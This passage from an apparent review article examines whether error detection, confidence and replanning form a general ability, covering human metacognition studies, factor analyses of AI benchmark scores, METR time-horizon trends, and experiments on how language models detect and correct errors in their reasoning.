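- Executive function: seeing a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, then choosing the answer that gave the sum of its numbers and its letters, in this case 14AN.

The table shows how strongly people's scores correlated for each pair of tasks. The last two columns use the same answers but different statistics.

| Pair of tasks | Average confidence | M-ratio, each person calculated separately | M-ratio, everyone modelled together |
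|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory and vision | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Episodic memory and knowledge | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Episodic memory and executive function | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Vision and knowledge | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Vision and executive function | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Knowledge and executive function | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

In the last column, only the correlation between episodic memory and vision was compatible with zero. Mazancieux and colleagues concluded that people judge their answers using a resource common to all the tasks and others specific to each task.

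Two later studies also support a limited general ability. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, fixed their analysis in advance and tested vision, episodic memory, and trivia about nutrition and the global economy. Tasks shared up to 15–20% of their variance in metacognition, a correlation of about 0.4. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (2026) analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adults. Factor analysis indicated a weak general ability, plus separate components for perceptual and cognitive tasks.

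That structure resembles the nested model of executive functions, but the studies disagree about which tasks are most closely related. Lund and colleagues found the lowest correlation between their two trivia tasks, even though these looked alike and were equally hard. Mazancieux and colleagues found the highest correlation between a perceptual task (vision) and a cognitive one (general knowledge). If knowledge of the domain determined how well people judge their answers, similar domains should have correlated most.

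### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious reason is noise. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared scores from odd- and even-numbered trials for 17 measures of resolution. With 100 trials, the two sets of M-ratios correlated at 0.85. With 50 trials, the average correlation across all the measures was 0.42. Rahnev therefore recommends at least 100 trials per person for studies of individual differences.

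Mazancieux and colleagues used 40 trials per task. When they calculated each person's M-ratio separately, the six correlations between tasks averaged 0.15. If each task had a reliability of 0.42, Spearman's formula from the previous section would raise that average to 0.15 / 0.42 = 0.36. This correction is rough because the reliability comes from other tasks, but it brings the average much closer to the 0.48 they found when they modelled everyone together.

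The last column comes from a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's M-ratio at the same time and accounts for the uncertainty in each person's score. The separate calculation treats each score as exact. In simulations by Mazancieux and colleagues, the hierarchical model came closer to the true correlations with 40 trials, and the advantage disappeared with 400. Its estimates can still be imprecise, and the plausible range for the correlation between vision and knowledge ran from 0.36 to 0.94. The team had planned a different analysis, which they report in a supplement, and adopted the hierarchical model after collecting the data.

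More trials don't always produce higher correlations. In *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings*, Hu, Yang and Luo (2022) ran three experiments with 68 people each and 200 trials per task. M-ratios for perception and memory correlated at 0.27 in one experiment and 0.11 in another. In the third, both tasks were visual (comparing areas of colour and comparing numbers of dots), and the correlation was only 0.14. The hierarchical model gave estimates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.02, and all three ranges included zero. When they combined their first two experiments with six published ones, they estimated the correlation between perception and memory at 0.15 (0.07 to 0.24).

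They explain this by proposing that people infer confidence from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, and that a cue that works well in one task may work poorly in another. If so, two visual tasks needn't correlate more than a visual task and a memory task. But with 68 people, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.37, so the third experiment doesn't rule out a modest general ability.

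The choice of measure matters too. Rahnev found that AUROC2 and other uncorrected measures rise steeply as a task gets easier, while the M-ratio barely changes. Some of the studies that Rouault and colleagues combined used AUROC2 and others the M-ratio, so the scores did not all measure the same thing.

Some studies also used different task formats, pairing a visual task in which people chose between two stimuli with a memory task in which they said yes or no to a single word. Rouault and colleagues note that confidence is much less informative after a "no" than after a "yes", which could hide a shared ability. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* makes the same argument. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a study of 100 people that used two-choice questions for both vision and short-term memory and found a correlation of 0.31.

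These results point to a modest general component. The true correlation between distant tasks is probably between 0.15 and 0.5, which is too low to fit a pure single-capacity view.

### Sensing difficulty and noticing an error

Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the modest general component could be a sense of how hard each question is, so it may not be an ability to notice errors. In the Grenoble dot task, the two circles differed by 1 to 25 dots. A person who gave low ratings whenever the circles looked similar would have good resolution without ever noticing a wrong answer. If that is right, vision and general knowledge might correlate most because difficulty is easy to judge in both. People can see that two circles are nearly alike, and they know which facts are obscure. It is harder to tell which word pairs from a list will be hard to remember.

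Fleming and Lau recommend keeping difficulty roughly constant, so that changes in confidence reflect the person's thinking rather than differences between questions. One study cited by Rouault and colleagues tested error awareness alongside perception and memory, and found no correlation in resolution among the three. This is a single null result, but it involved the test closest to error detection.

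A sense of difficulty is still useful. A programmer who knows that date calculations are easy to get wrong will check them first, though she will be as suspicious of the correct ones as of the wrong ones.

### Confidence carries over better than resolution

People who are confident in one task tend to be confident in others. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, average confidence correlated at 0.58 and 0.29 between perception and memory, and at 0.73 between the two visual tasks.

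In *Does domain matter?*, Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019) tested more practical skills: general knowledge, financial calculation, probability calculation and emotion recognition. Calibration correlated across the four domains, but resolution did not. A second index of resolution, the difference between average confidence in right and in wrong answers, did not correlate across domains either. Intelligence and working memory also predicted calibration more consistently than they predicted resolution.

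Part of this contrast may come from measurement. Rahnev compared scores from different days and found that the reliability of average confidence was above 0.86 at every number of trials he used. For the M-ratio, it was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. If both traits had a true correlation of 0.5 across two tasks, and the tasks were tested on different days with 50 trials each, the expected correlation would be 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.43 for confidence and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for the M-ratio. Confidence would then look general and the M-ratio specific to each task. These reliabilities come from one dataset of 70 people. Testing both tasks on one day avoids changes between days, but a passing state such as tiredness could affect both tasks and make resolution look more general than it is.

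Hu and colleagues offer a different account, in which confidence combines two things: how the current question felt, and what the person believes about their ability at the task in general. The weight on the first is

weight on experience = 1 / (1 + σ²)

where σ is how loosely the person thinks the feeling tracks actual performance. With σ = 1 the weight is 0.5, and with σ = 2 it falls to 0.2. Across eight experiments, this weight correlated at 0.48 between perception and memory. People may therefore form confidence in much the same way everywhere, while how accurate it is depends on the task. However, the model infers the weight partly from how much a person's ratings vary, so a habit of using a wide or narrow part of the scale could also produce some of the correlation.

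### Judging answers and planning moves

The single-capacity view predicts that people with good resolution will also be good planners. *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* reports a factor analysis in which a planning puzzle called the Tower of London, a reasoning test and a digit-memory test loaded on one factor, while the M-ratio loaded on a separate factor and shared less than 1% of its variance with the other tests. Rouault and colleagues also found no relation between the M-ratio for perception and reasoning ability in a sample of about 1,000 people.

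The 1% figure overstates the separation because M-ratios are noisy and factor analysis counts noise as unique variance. But one strong capacity for both judging answers and planning would probably have produced a larger figure.

Planning tests don't agree very well with each other either. In the Tower of London, people move three coloured balls between pegs that hold one, two and three balls, trying to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. It is a close relative of the Tower of Hanoi, and researchers long treated the two as interchangeable. Sheehan (2015), in *A Tale of Two Towers*, collected the correlations that earlier studies had found between them:

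| Study | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zook and colleagues (2004) | 0.27 | 7% |
| Welsh and colleagues (1999) | 0.37 | 14% |
| Satterlee-Cartmell (1997) | 0.60 | 36% |
| Welsh and colleagues (2000) | 0.66 | 44% |

Some of the higher correlations came from longer versions of the Tower of London (25 puzzles in the 1999 study and 30 in the 1997 study), as one would expect if noise were part of the problem. In the study with the highest correlation, the researchers also matched the two tests for the number of attempts allowed and the minimum number of moves. Sheehan then gave 29 preschoolers versions of the two tests with similar rules and structure and found a strong correlation, especially on the harder puzzles, though the correlation depended on whether children were allowed to quit early.

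*Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents* cites a reliability of about 0.74 for the Tower of London when young adults repeated it after a week. If the Tower of Hanoi is equally reliable, the correlations in the table imply true correlations between 0.36 and 0.89. At 0.89 the puzzles would be nearly the same test, while at 0.36 even a small change in the rules would require substantially different abilities.

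The task impurity problem affects these puzzles too. Agelink van Rentergem and Schagen note in *Computational Modeling of Planning and Inhibition in the Tower of London* that one person may score low because they can't think enough steps ahead, and another because they lose patience with comparing routes. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* adds that different scores on the test, such as the time before the first move and the number of puzzles solved, may not measure the same thing.

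Neither puzzle measures replanning well, because people have all the information from the start, the goal never changes, and nothing interrupts them. People who make a wrong move do have to recover from it, but the usual scores don't separate good recovery from a good first plan.

Two tests come closer to real life. In the Six Elements test, people have to make progress on six tasks in too little time to finish them, so they must decide when to switch. In the Multiple Errands test, they run errands in a real shopping area while following a set of rules, and have to adapt to whatever they find there. Shallice and Burgess introduced both tests in a 1991 study of three patients with frontal brain injuries. The patients did well on intelligence tests and many standard tests of executive function, but had great trouble organising themselves in these open-ended situations. Being able to solve well-defined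 problems evidently doesn't guarantee that someone can manage everyday tasks like errands. But a study of three patients can't show how closely the two skills are related in the general population.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists have also studied errors that experimenters did not plant. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason distinguishes slips, in which the plan is right but the action goes wrong, from mistakes, in which someone carries out a wrong plan as intended. A traveller who means to buy a ticket to York but presses the button for the station listed below it has made a slip, while one who relies on the weekend timetable on a weekday has made a mistake.

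People catch slips, which are errors in carrying out a method, more readily than errors in choosing one. Carl Martin Allwood (1984) found this when he had students think aloud while they solved statistics problems. Abigail Sellen collected people's reports of everyday errors and described several ways people notice them. Sometimes the action itself feels wrong, sometimes the result looks wrong, and sometimes something blocks the action, as when a key won't turn in the neighbour's door. Such reports are good evidence of how people detect errors but not of how often they do, because people can't report errors they never noticed.

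The difference makes sense if detection means comparing what happened with some standard. For a slip, the standard is the person's intention, which is already in mind: the traveller wanted York, and the screen shows another town. This comparison doesn't reveal a mistake, because she did what she meant to do. To catch a mistake, she needs a different standard, such as knowing that the weekday timetable has different trains. This fits the component or domain-bound view better than the single-capacity view. Comparing actions with intentions could work much the same way in every domain, while catching a bad plan would depend on knowing the domain.

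Catching slips (errors in carrying out a plan) more often than mistakes (errors in the plan itself) doesn't conclusively show that people use separate abilities to detect them, because a single ability would also catch obvious errors more often than hidden ones. A better test would measure how often the same people catch each kind of error across several domains. If detection is one ability, those who catch most of their slips should also catch more of their mistakes than others who know the domain equally well.

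## How abilities correlate across AI models

Scores on many tests are easier to collect from AI models than from people. Developers and independent groups run each new model on dozens of benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring rules, and publish many of the results. When researchers analyse these scores the way psychologists analyse human test scores, they usually find a strong general factor. But this is weak evidence about noticing errors and replanning, because models differ so much in size and age and few benchmarks score either ability separately.

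Most of these studies are exploratory, meaning that the program finds the groupings instead of testing ones the researcher chose in advance. Some use factor analysis. Others use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

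share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component accounts for 77% of the variance in scores. It would still account for 20% if the benchmarks were unrelated, so researchers usually generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones. Factor analysis excludes the variance specific to each benchmark, so it tends to give a somewhat smaller share from the same scores.

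### A large first factor

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than a single dominant one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50), so these two abilities can move in opposite directions. The sample was small, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

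*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed 591 models, which remained after near-copies were removed from an initial 3,862. Scores on the 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical mental tests in people. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, so their scores had little noise. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Nine of the twelve also came from one collection of exam questions, so the set was less varied than a human intelligence test.

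Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed how closely the first component follows scale. Within a family of models that a developer trains in the same way at several sizes,

capability = θ × log(computing power used in training) + ν

where θ and ν are constants for that family. This line explained more than 90% of the variance within each family. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well OpenAI's GPT-4 would do as an agent, using its scores on simpler benchmarks and a formula fitted only to weaker models. Agents have to recover from some errors to do well on such tasks, but the prediction did not need any measure of recovery.

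Later studies have found a general factor in newer models too. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that all ten of their benchmarks, including two on which models work as agents, loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied models released up to the end of 2025. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress), covers a wider range of benchmarks, all created since 2023.

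| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Method | Share of variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
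| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% |

### Scale and release date

Models' scores can correlate just because some models are larger or newer than others. Developers have generally trained newer models with more data and computing power, so newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If it accounted for 60% in each of five benchmarks and nothing else linked them, every pair would correlate at 0.60. The first component would then explain (1 + 4 × 0.60) / 5 = 68% of the variance, more than the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical of human tests.

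When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, so this adjustment leaves much of the effect of scale in place.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own comparison of benchmarks. The median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so the small difference between the two figures is weaker evidence for a general ability than it seems.

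Comparing only models from the same period should reduce this problem. Krakauer found that, across four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released in the year to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. He suggests that models have begun to specialise since developers started training them to reason at length, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

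Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The first component weights the five benchmarks about equally, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five remainders that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −1/4. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They were between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and short programming problems.

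Kearns examined model size directly, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks, most of them reasoning puzzles. Controlling for parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns then fitted a model in which size influences abilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve. This produced three factors instead, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor was mostly a proxy for size. However, keeping the curve but leaving out size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have depended more on assuming that scores rise in a straight line than on whether the analysis included size.

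If larger models do better at everything because scale strengthens one general capacity, adjusting for scale removes part of that capacity's effect along with the confound, so the correlations can fall even if the single-capacity view is right. Any remaining correlation doesn't prove a shared capacity either, since it could come from developers training on overlapping text, using similar methods and trying to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

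Epoch AI describes the alternatives as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all of that work because customers want every ability, so benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

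Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component. Models that score high on this component do better than their general level predicts on agent tasks, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, and worse on vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agentic coding. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which could make any pattern look more regular than it is.

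The second component groups several different agent tasks whose scores still correlate after accounting for the general factor. This could reflect a general ability to keep long tasks on course. But the pattern could also arise because Anthropic trained its models on many kinds of agent task, or because the tasks share demands such as using tools correctly.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a perfect adjustment for scale would not separate error-handling from other abilities, because most benchmarks score only the final result. Suppose one agent makes errors on 40 of 100 tasks and repairs none, while another makes errors on 80 and repairs them on half of those tasks. Both complete 60 tasks and get the same score.

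A direct test would need to score many models of similar size and age separately on detecting errors, locating them, correcting them and replanning, in several domains. No published factor analysis appears to have done this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists error monitoring and error correction as separate abilities, but this is a proposed classification that was not derived from scores.

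The closest factor study, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), examined confidence by asking 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve particular problems. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which problems were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. When one model answered yes and another no, their answers gave almost no indication of which would do better, after adjusting for each model's overall ability. A model's confidence predicted other models' performance about as well as its own.

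This resembles the sense of difficulty that may explain part of the correlation in people's metacognition, and a model could learn it from its training text. Some models also answered yes more often than others across different benchmarks, just as confident people tend to be confident across tasks. The shared difficulty scale did not clearly extend to mathematics or scientific programming. In mathematics, confidence seemed more informative for models trained to reason, but only because they tried to solve the problem before answering. Moran and Whiting wanted to exclude this kind of self-knowledge, but working through a problem again may be quite useful for an agent that needs to catch its errors.

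Other studies compare how well models solve problems with how well they judge solutions. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), 11 models solved problems and chose the better of two solutions. The correlation between the two skills across models and problem categories was between 0.08 and 0.19 on each of four benchmarks. This is evidence against the idea that judging solutions is just a by-product of being good at the task. But a stronger model may make subtler errors, which would make its own work harder to judge and lower the correlation. The result also doesn't show whether a model that judges well in mathematics judges well elsewhere.

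Calibration seems to follow general capability less closely than many other scores do, according to *Safetywashing* (2024). Two newer studies are too small to add much. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) ran a component analysis on five self-monitoring tasks but tested only eight models, so its loadings have a standard error of about 0.35. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested four models and found that the most informative confidence ratings carried about twice as much information as the least informative. An earlier version reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Correcting errors in the answer key weakened this relationship on one set of questions and eliminated it on the other.

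Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the correct rule changes without warning. Unlike people taking the usual test, the models could see the full history of their moves. Scores on a hard version correlated at 0.24 with scores on another test of task switching. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or moderately negative.

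Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, labelled each step in 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. After adjusting for the task and the harness, they found two factors in the agents' behaviour, which they named "planful" and "deliberate". Planful models tended to succeed more often. However, Zhao and colleagues had already discarded behaviours that were inconsistent across tasks, so their method guaranteed some generality. The factors also describe an agent's style of work, and an agent can write many plans yet fail to notice that the current one has stopped working.

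### Growth in different domains

If one capacity limits how long agents can work in every domain, progress in different domains should be linked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares this progress in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

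METR used nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments. Leaving out the correction for lucky guesses, its model is

odds of failure = e^(β × log₂(t / h))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply tasks get harder as they get longer. With β = 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

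For benchmarks that publish results by task or level of difficulty, METR estimated h and β together. For those that publish only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6 and found the h that would produce that score. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original method. The task lengths are less certain because people had timed themselves on only some of the benchmarks, and METR had to estimate the times for the others.

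In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and contest mathematics. Their horizons for operating a computer through web pages or screenshots were 40 to 100 times shorter, but grew at about the same pace as those in the first group, which doubled every two to six months. If horizons double every four months, a fiftyfold gap is a lag of 5.6 doublings, or just under two years.

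Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR used a different method for driving, and the software is a separate system built only for that purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether skills within a language model grow together. METR also left video questions out of the main comparison because longer videos were barely harder for models than shorter ones.

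A simple equation describes parallel growth from different starting points:

log(horizon in a domain) = starting level for that domain + growth rate × time

On the single-capacity view, the growth rate reflects improvement in one general ability, and the starting level reflects obstacles specific to the domain. In computer use, one such obstacle may be clicking accurately. One benchmark's paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent might notice every misplaced click and know what to do next, but still miss the button. Inaccurate clicking less obviously explains the starting level on the other computer-use benchmark, where agents could read the page as text.

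The domain-bound view can explain the same equation. Developers may improve separate skills at similar rates because each benefits from more computing power, data and investment. Computer use may have started later or had less suitable training data. On the component view, a general improvement in replanning could lengthen horizons in every domain, while weaknesses in detecting errors in particular domains keep some horizons short. Horizons can also grow because models make fewer errors, even if they handle errors no better.

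The choice of benchmarks may make growth look more uniform than it is. METR notes that researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and that tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. METR's sample included few domains with short horizons and almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

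Departures from the trend would be more informative than the trend itself. An example would be if extra training in recovering from programming errors lengthened a model's horizon in other domains more than expected from its size and release date.

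## Experiments on how models detect, locate and correct errors

Researchers can give a model a flawed solution and test separately whether it detects, locates and corrects the error, whereas benchmark scores combine these stages. In an early experiment described by Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Huang and colleagues (2023) had models answer a reasoning problem, then criticise and revise the answer without help, and found that accuracy often fell. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models were bad at locating errors in reasoning but could correct them once told where they were. Reasoning models, which developers have since trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, recover much more often from errors planted in their reasoning and seem to be misled less by errors earlier in a conversation.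 But progress is uneven, and Chen and colleagues still concluded in July 2026 that unaided review does not reliably improve reasoning.

### Scoring the stages separately

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 multi-step school maths problems. Li then gave each model back its wrong solutions. In separate prompts, Li asked the model to say whether the solution was correct, to check it and fix any errors, or to fix it using a hint about where the error was. The hint came from the model's own attempt to locate the error, so it could be wrong.

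| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected unaided | Corrected with hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors, five out of 30. Li calls this pattern the Accuracy-Correction Paradox, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) already cites it as a finding, but the evidence is weak. The other two models together corrected 27.8% of their errors, and a model with that true rate would still correct five or fewer out of 30 about 12% of the time.

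Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't mean that stronger models are worse at correcting errors, because a strong model gets the easy problems right the first time and its remaining errors come from harder ones. Li suggests these errors are also "deeper". Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

That difference in the mix of errors could explain the whole gap. For example, if both models corrected 36% of calculation errors and 11% of all others, GPT-3.5 would correct 26.5% of its errors and DeepSeek-Chat 16.5%. At the same rates, Claude 3 Haiku would correct only 20%, but it corrected 29%, so the type of error probably isn't the full explanation. The error types are also uncertain because each model classified its own errors.

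Repeated attempts provide better evidence that DeepSeek-Chat's errors were hard to fix. If three attempts each had the same independent chance of success as the first, GPT-3.5 would correct 1 − (1 − 0.268)³ = 61% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 64% and DeepSeek-Chat 42%. They actually corrected 68%, 61% and 20%. The two weaker models did about as well as independent attempts would, while DeepSeek-Chat kept getting the same problems wrong. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of program repair that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that recovery depended mostly on the task.

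A model that solves a problem again from scratch can reach the right answer without recognizing that the first attempt was wrong. This also explains how Claude 3 Haiku could correct 43 errors after detecting only 15. At least 28 of its corrections were to solutions it had not called incorrect when asked.

The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions and so didn't measure how often each model would reject a correct one. A model that always answered "incorrect" would detect every error. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku may therefore differ mainly in how readily they call a solution wrong, much as two people can differ in overall confidence even when their confidence tracks their errors equally well.

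### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

Comparing models on their own errors puts the better models at a disadvantage, so Silver and colleagues planted similar errors in every model's solutions. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of a solution. Another model then changed a detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the original model continued the solution as if it had written the altered text itself. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 instead, which gave an overtime rate of $15. Llama 3.3 then pointed out that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

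In a second version, every model continued the same altered beginnings, which came from a model outside the comparison. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | School maths, no planted error | Error in own text | Error in another model's text | Competition maths, no planted error | Error in own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
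| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Silver and colleagues also used variations on some of the school problems, along with the originals they were based on. Across all four sets, R1 solved 77% to 90% of problems after a planted error, while the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters solved 6% to 28%.

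The small models solved almost nine in ten school math problems when nobody interfered, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain most of their failures. This is evidence against a simple domain-bound view that anyone who knows the domain well enough will catch the error.

The results for QwQ, a reasoning model like R1, suggest that recovery can also depend on writing style. On school maths, QwQ recovered far more often in its own text than in another model's. R1 did about equally well with both. Silver and colleagues observed that the style of the opening affected whether QwQ began its usual self-checking.

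These experiments score only the final answer, so they can't distinguish a model that missed the error from one that noticed it but couldn't fix it. Silver and colleagues also caution that planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally.

### Missing one's own errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own answer. The measure is

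blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Some questions were trivial, such as which letter comes after A. On these, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message but 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own answer, a blind spot of 1 − 0.427 / 0.997 = 57%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Tsui found a similar average, 62.8%, in tests of logical deduction and of tracking objects as they change places.

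These models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left alone, because adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B went from solving 4.5% of problems to solving 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it solved with reasoning on. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they did better with errors in their own text. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In typical collections for non-reasoning models, at least half of the examples contain no word such as "wait" or "however", while the median example contains 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

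But the two conditions differ in more than whose error it is, because a model has to respond after a user's message but would normally stop after completing its own answer. "Wait" may help partly because it makes the model continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

Planted errors also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught at least that share in their own work. They may have been unable to catch the rest regardless of who made the errors, so 64.5% is not an estimate of the share of correctable errors that models miss in ordinary use.

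### Limits of reasoning models

Some reasoning models can recognise bad reasoning but don't always recover from it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. They first asked each model to judge a passage of reasoning, then inserted the same passage into the model's thinking while it solved a problem.

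The models easily recognised irrelevant passages, such as one about photosynthesis in an algebra problem. But when such a passage appeared in their own thinking, they tended to continue from it. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages.

The models were poor even at recognizing wrong solutions to the right problem, judging them much less accurately than they solved the problems themselves. However, they had been told not to solve the problem while judging, which ruled out one of the best ways to check. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with wrong solutions, but the models were still less accurate than when they started from scratch.

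These results look much worse than R1's in the experiment by Silver and colleagues. R1 is roughly ten times as large as the largest of these models, and it only had to recover from one altered detail instead of a full line of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much reasoning models correct their own answers when no errors have been planted. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models and examined what happened after the first answer appeared in the chain of thought. In more than 90% of cases, the next stretch of reasoning confirmed the existing answer. It usually corrected a wrong answer less than 2% of the time. Reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

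Part of the reason is that a model has nothing to correct when its first answer is right. If a model's first answer is right 85% of the time, a gain of 3 percentage points still removes a fifth of its errors. Kang and colleagues also couldn't count errors that a model corrected before reaching its first answer, so their figures understate how much models correct themselves.

### Locating the first error

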